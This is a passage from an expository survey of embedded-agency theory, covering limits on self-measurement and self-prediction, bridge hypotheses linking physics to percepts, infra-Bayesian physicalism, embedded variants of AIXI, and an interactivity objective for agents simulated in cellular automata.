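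An observer can't predict anything about an object if the object and the measuring system can start in any joint state. They can then also end in any joint state, so every reading is compatible with every final state of the object. Gonda and colleagues note that this holds in any theory with reversible dynamics. Prediction requires the object and the record to hold the same information at the same time, while a record of the past requires only the copy in the record.

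With partial initial information and a complete record, an observer can find out exactly which state it has put an object into, but it can't choose that state in advance. To learn the exact final state, it has to use a procedure that could have left the object in any state. It can instead use a procedure that fixes some of the object's variables in advance, but it can fix at most half of them, and if it does, it learns nothing about the other half from its record.

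These results depend on a simple model. The dynamics are linear, which suits particles on springs or small departures from a known motion, but not most interactions. There is only one observer, and it knows which interaction took place without having to store that knowledge anywhere in its body. It also doesn't choose what to measure, and Gonda and colleagues say their set-up can't represent such a choice. The trade-off therefore concerns which procedures exist and doesn't explain how an agent would select one.

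The half limit doesn't prevent most practical goals from being achieved, either. An observer with partial initial information can repeatably learn the positions of all the particles in a room, which would presumably show whether there was an apricot on the plate. The limit matters for a goal that depends on an exact microscopic state.

### Limits that need no physics

Other limits on embedded observers hold under any laws of nature. David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) describes an inference device by its setup and its yes-or-no answer, both facts about the universe that contains it. A device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees a correct answer. No device can infer its own answer, because "yes" and "no" are both wrong answers to the question "Is your answer no?"

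Wolpert extends this to pairs of devices. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be their answers, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If the first device can infer the second's answer, it has a setup that guarantees $Y_1 = Y_2$. If the second can infer the first's, it has a setup that guarantees $Y_2 = -Y_1$. When both setups occur together, $Y_1 = Y_2 = -Y_1$, which is impossible. So at least one device cannot infer the other's answer, however fast its computer or large its memory.

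This rules out a world with two perfect predictors, but the contradiction arises only for questions about the devices' own answers. It doesn't prevent a device from being right about every apricot.

Thomas Breuer's *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) concerns an observer that measures a system containing it. Suppose the observer has 1,024 possible states and the rest of its world has 4, which gives 4,096 states for the whole. The observer's record is part of its own present state, and each observer state occurs in four states of the whole. The record is the same in all four, so the observer can't use it to tell them apart. Breuer concludes that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random.

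Breuer's theorem limits how many states an observer can distinguish, but a reliable assumption about the starting point can reduce the number it needs to distinguish. In the two-pointer measurement, the observer knew where its pointers started, so only some combinations of observer and object states can occur afterwards. No two of those combinations contain the same observer state, so the observer can know its own state and the object's exactly without contradicting the theorem.

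### Connecting physics to percepts

An observer can't tell from a record alone what it is a record of. Gonda and colleagues give their observer this knowledge, and point out that without it the observer couldn't connect its record to the object at all. An agent that learns about the world from scratch must also learn how its records relate to objects.

A physical theory describes particles or fields, while an agent's data come in other terms, such as a red patch in the upper left of an image. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) discusses bridge hypotheses, which connect the two. One such hypothesis might be that the red patch appears whenever certain cells on a certain camera chip carry a charge. Caspar Oesterheld, whom Demski and Garrabrant cite, describes the difficulty as a mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff".

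One way to formalise this is to let the agent consider pairs $(w, g)$, where $w$ is a physical theory and $g$ is a rule that turns physical states into percepts. The agent weighs each pair by

$$2^{-\ell(w)-\ell(g)},$$

where $\ell$ is length in bits. The rule has to count towards the length, because otherwise it could simply list the percepts so far and make any physical theory fit. Even a good rule has a price. If the world contains a trillion places that could be the agent's camera, identifying the right one takes about 40 bits.

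AIXI doesn't separate the two. Its programs print percepts, so a program that simulates a physical world must also contain code that reads the agent's percepts off the simulation. This doesn't ordinarily harm prediction. But an agent built on AIXI's principles may mispredict what would happen if it dropped an anvil on its own computer. Every program that fits its history has kept printing percepts so far, including through many other accidents, so the agent may well expect to keep perceiving and acting after the anvil lands. Researchers call this the anvil problem. An agent with an explicit bridge hypothesis could work out that a crushed camera chip carries no charge and that a crushed computer chooses no actions.

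The separation also lets the designer define a goal on $w$, the physical side, and leave $g$ to account for the evidence. This still requires identifying the apricots in $w$, and identifying them again whenever the agent replaces its physical theory.

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares describes two problems for an agent that is part of its universe. In the induction problem, the agent has to use sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it. In the interaction problem, it has to learn to achieve complex goals in such a universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had posed the corresponding problems for agents outside their environment, and Soares examines what goes wrong when one tries to adapt their versions. One difficulty is that replacing a predictor that is part of the universe produces a different universe, so it's unclear how to compare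 the two predictors' scores. Solomonoff's predictors can be scored on the same sequence because predicting it doesn't change it. Soares states the problems more exactly but doesn't supply an agent that solves them.

Vanessa Kosoy proposes a more complete theory in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Her agent has joint beliefs about physical facts and the results of computations, including computations it is too small to carry out. "Infra-Bayesian" means the agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of a world and leave the rest open, which suits an agent that can't model everything.

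An operation called the bridge transform then identifies which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a computation if a different result would have required different physical facts. A calculator that shows 56 is running $7 \times 8$, because it would have shown a different number if the product had been different. A stone isn't running it, because the stone would be the same either way. The agent exists wherever the world runs its program, so it can locate itself by the same method, and no one has to specify which camera is its own.

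The agent's goal depends on which computations the world runs and what they return. Because the goal is about external facts, a photograph in front of the lens doesn't satisfy it. The goal should also survive a change of physical theory, because it isn't written in terms of particles or fields. The approach works poorly for a goal about apricots, since the designer would have to say which computation an apricot is, and a detailed enough simulation might run the same one. It seems better suited to goals about minds, at least for people who think minds are computations.

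In its original form, the theory requires that running an additional computation never makes things worse by the agent's standards. So the agent could value happy minds, but it could never want to prevent a computation from running, even one that amounted to suffering.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Another approach starts from AIXI and tries to remove the assumption that the agent is outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to formalize and prove the common criticisms of AIXI as an embedded agent. They focus on a variant that treats its own actions as data, with a single universal distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, whereas ordinary AIXI treats its actions as free inputs to the environment.

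When the agent is part of the world, its model includes its own behaviour, but this creates a problem about actions it doesn't take. Suppose it always fetches the fruit and never raises the photograph. Two hypotheses can agree about fetching, and about how likely the agent is to raise the photograph, but disagree completely about what would happen if it did. The agent's history will always support both equally. The error bound for Solomonoff's predictor doesn't cover actions the agent never takes. The bound also requires the sequence to come from a computable source, and a sequence that includes an uncomputable agent's choices may not.

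Complete certainty about its own behaviour would be worse. If an agent gives action $A$ a probability of zero, the probability of a result $B$ given $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

Demski and Garrabrant show that logic doesn't remove the difficulty. Their example is an agent that can take 5 dollars or 10 and looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. With enough time, it finds a proof that taking the 10 would bring nothing, so it takes the 5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if…then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

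Wyeth and Hutter study where AIXI fails and don't propose a method for giving an agent goals about external states. The variant they study still needs a goal, and if that goal is to maximize AIXI's reward, it is a percept objective like AIXI's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a positive theory on the same idea. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a universe that includes both the agent and its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. If the true universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when other agents are learning at the same time.

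The condition is hard to meet because AIXI's hypotheses don't include a world that contains AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with reflective oracles, an idea of Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano. An oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no computer can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it answers at random whenever a definite answer would contradict itself. An agent that can consult a reflective oracle can have hypotheses that include agents as powerful as itself.

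An agent that treats its own action as evidence behaves differently towards agents like itself. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If an agent believes that the other will make the same choice with probability $c$, it expects $3c$ from cooperating and $c + 5(1-c)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $c$ is above 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent whose prior favours short programs always expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings, because universes with similar agents take fewer bits to describe. They also prove that their agents approach a kind of equilibrium in which each does as well as it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about this similarity.

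This is evidential decision theory. Critics object that it can recommend an action because the action is evidence of a good result, even if it does nothing to cause that result. For example, an agent that has noticed it hums whenever the fruit turns out to be real might start humming in the hope of a real apricot. Defenders reply that an agent that understood why it hums would no longer treat humming as evidence. This reply is plausible, but it requires the agent to have a good model of itself.

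Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem of how an agent can predict a world it is part of, but only for an idealised agent. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. The theory also makes no progress beyond AIXI on the question of goals. Its agents are reinforcement learners, so they pursue reward, and convergence doesn't let them determine which of two observationally equivalent universes has an apricot on the plate.

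### An agent simulated by its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives its agent a limited size. The environment is an endless computer that can simulate any algorithm, and every small part of it follows the same local rule. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite pattern on the grid, with regions for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

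They prove that such an agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory acting in a POMDP, provided that nothing can affect its internal state except through its inputs. This gives an exact condition for when someone can safely model an embedded agent like Emmy as if it were outside its world, like Alexei, except that its size is limited. If the internal state occupies a block of 10 by 10 cells, all 44 cells around the block can affect it at the next step, so they all have to count as inputs. If the agent's official sensor covered only a few of them, the others could also change its memory, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

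Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal, which they call interactivity. Let $b_t$ be the agent's input and output at step $t$, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(b_t \ldots b_{t+T-1}) - K(b_t \ldots b_{t+T-1} \mid b_0 \ldots b_{t-1}).$$

The score is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour easy to predict. Constant behaviour scores close to zero because it is simple, and random behaviour does too because the past doesn't help predict it. The agent's capacity limits how high the score can go, and more capacity always allows a higher score. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, on a practical version of the score, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. This version compares the prediction errors of a learning agent with those of one that has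 stopped learning.

Interactivity is a self-directed information strategy, since it depends only on what crosses the agent's boundary. It therefore doesn't give the agent a goal about external states, even though the agent is entirely part of the environment. Lewandowski and colleagues let each agent observe only its own actions, so that they could test learning algorithms without building an environment. Agents with deep linear networks learned to produce slowly changing waves of actions, and deeper networks scored much higher. Agents with a standard kind of nonlinear network failed to keep their scores up. The successful agents kept learning and kept their scores up even though they observed nothing outside themselves.
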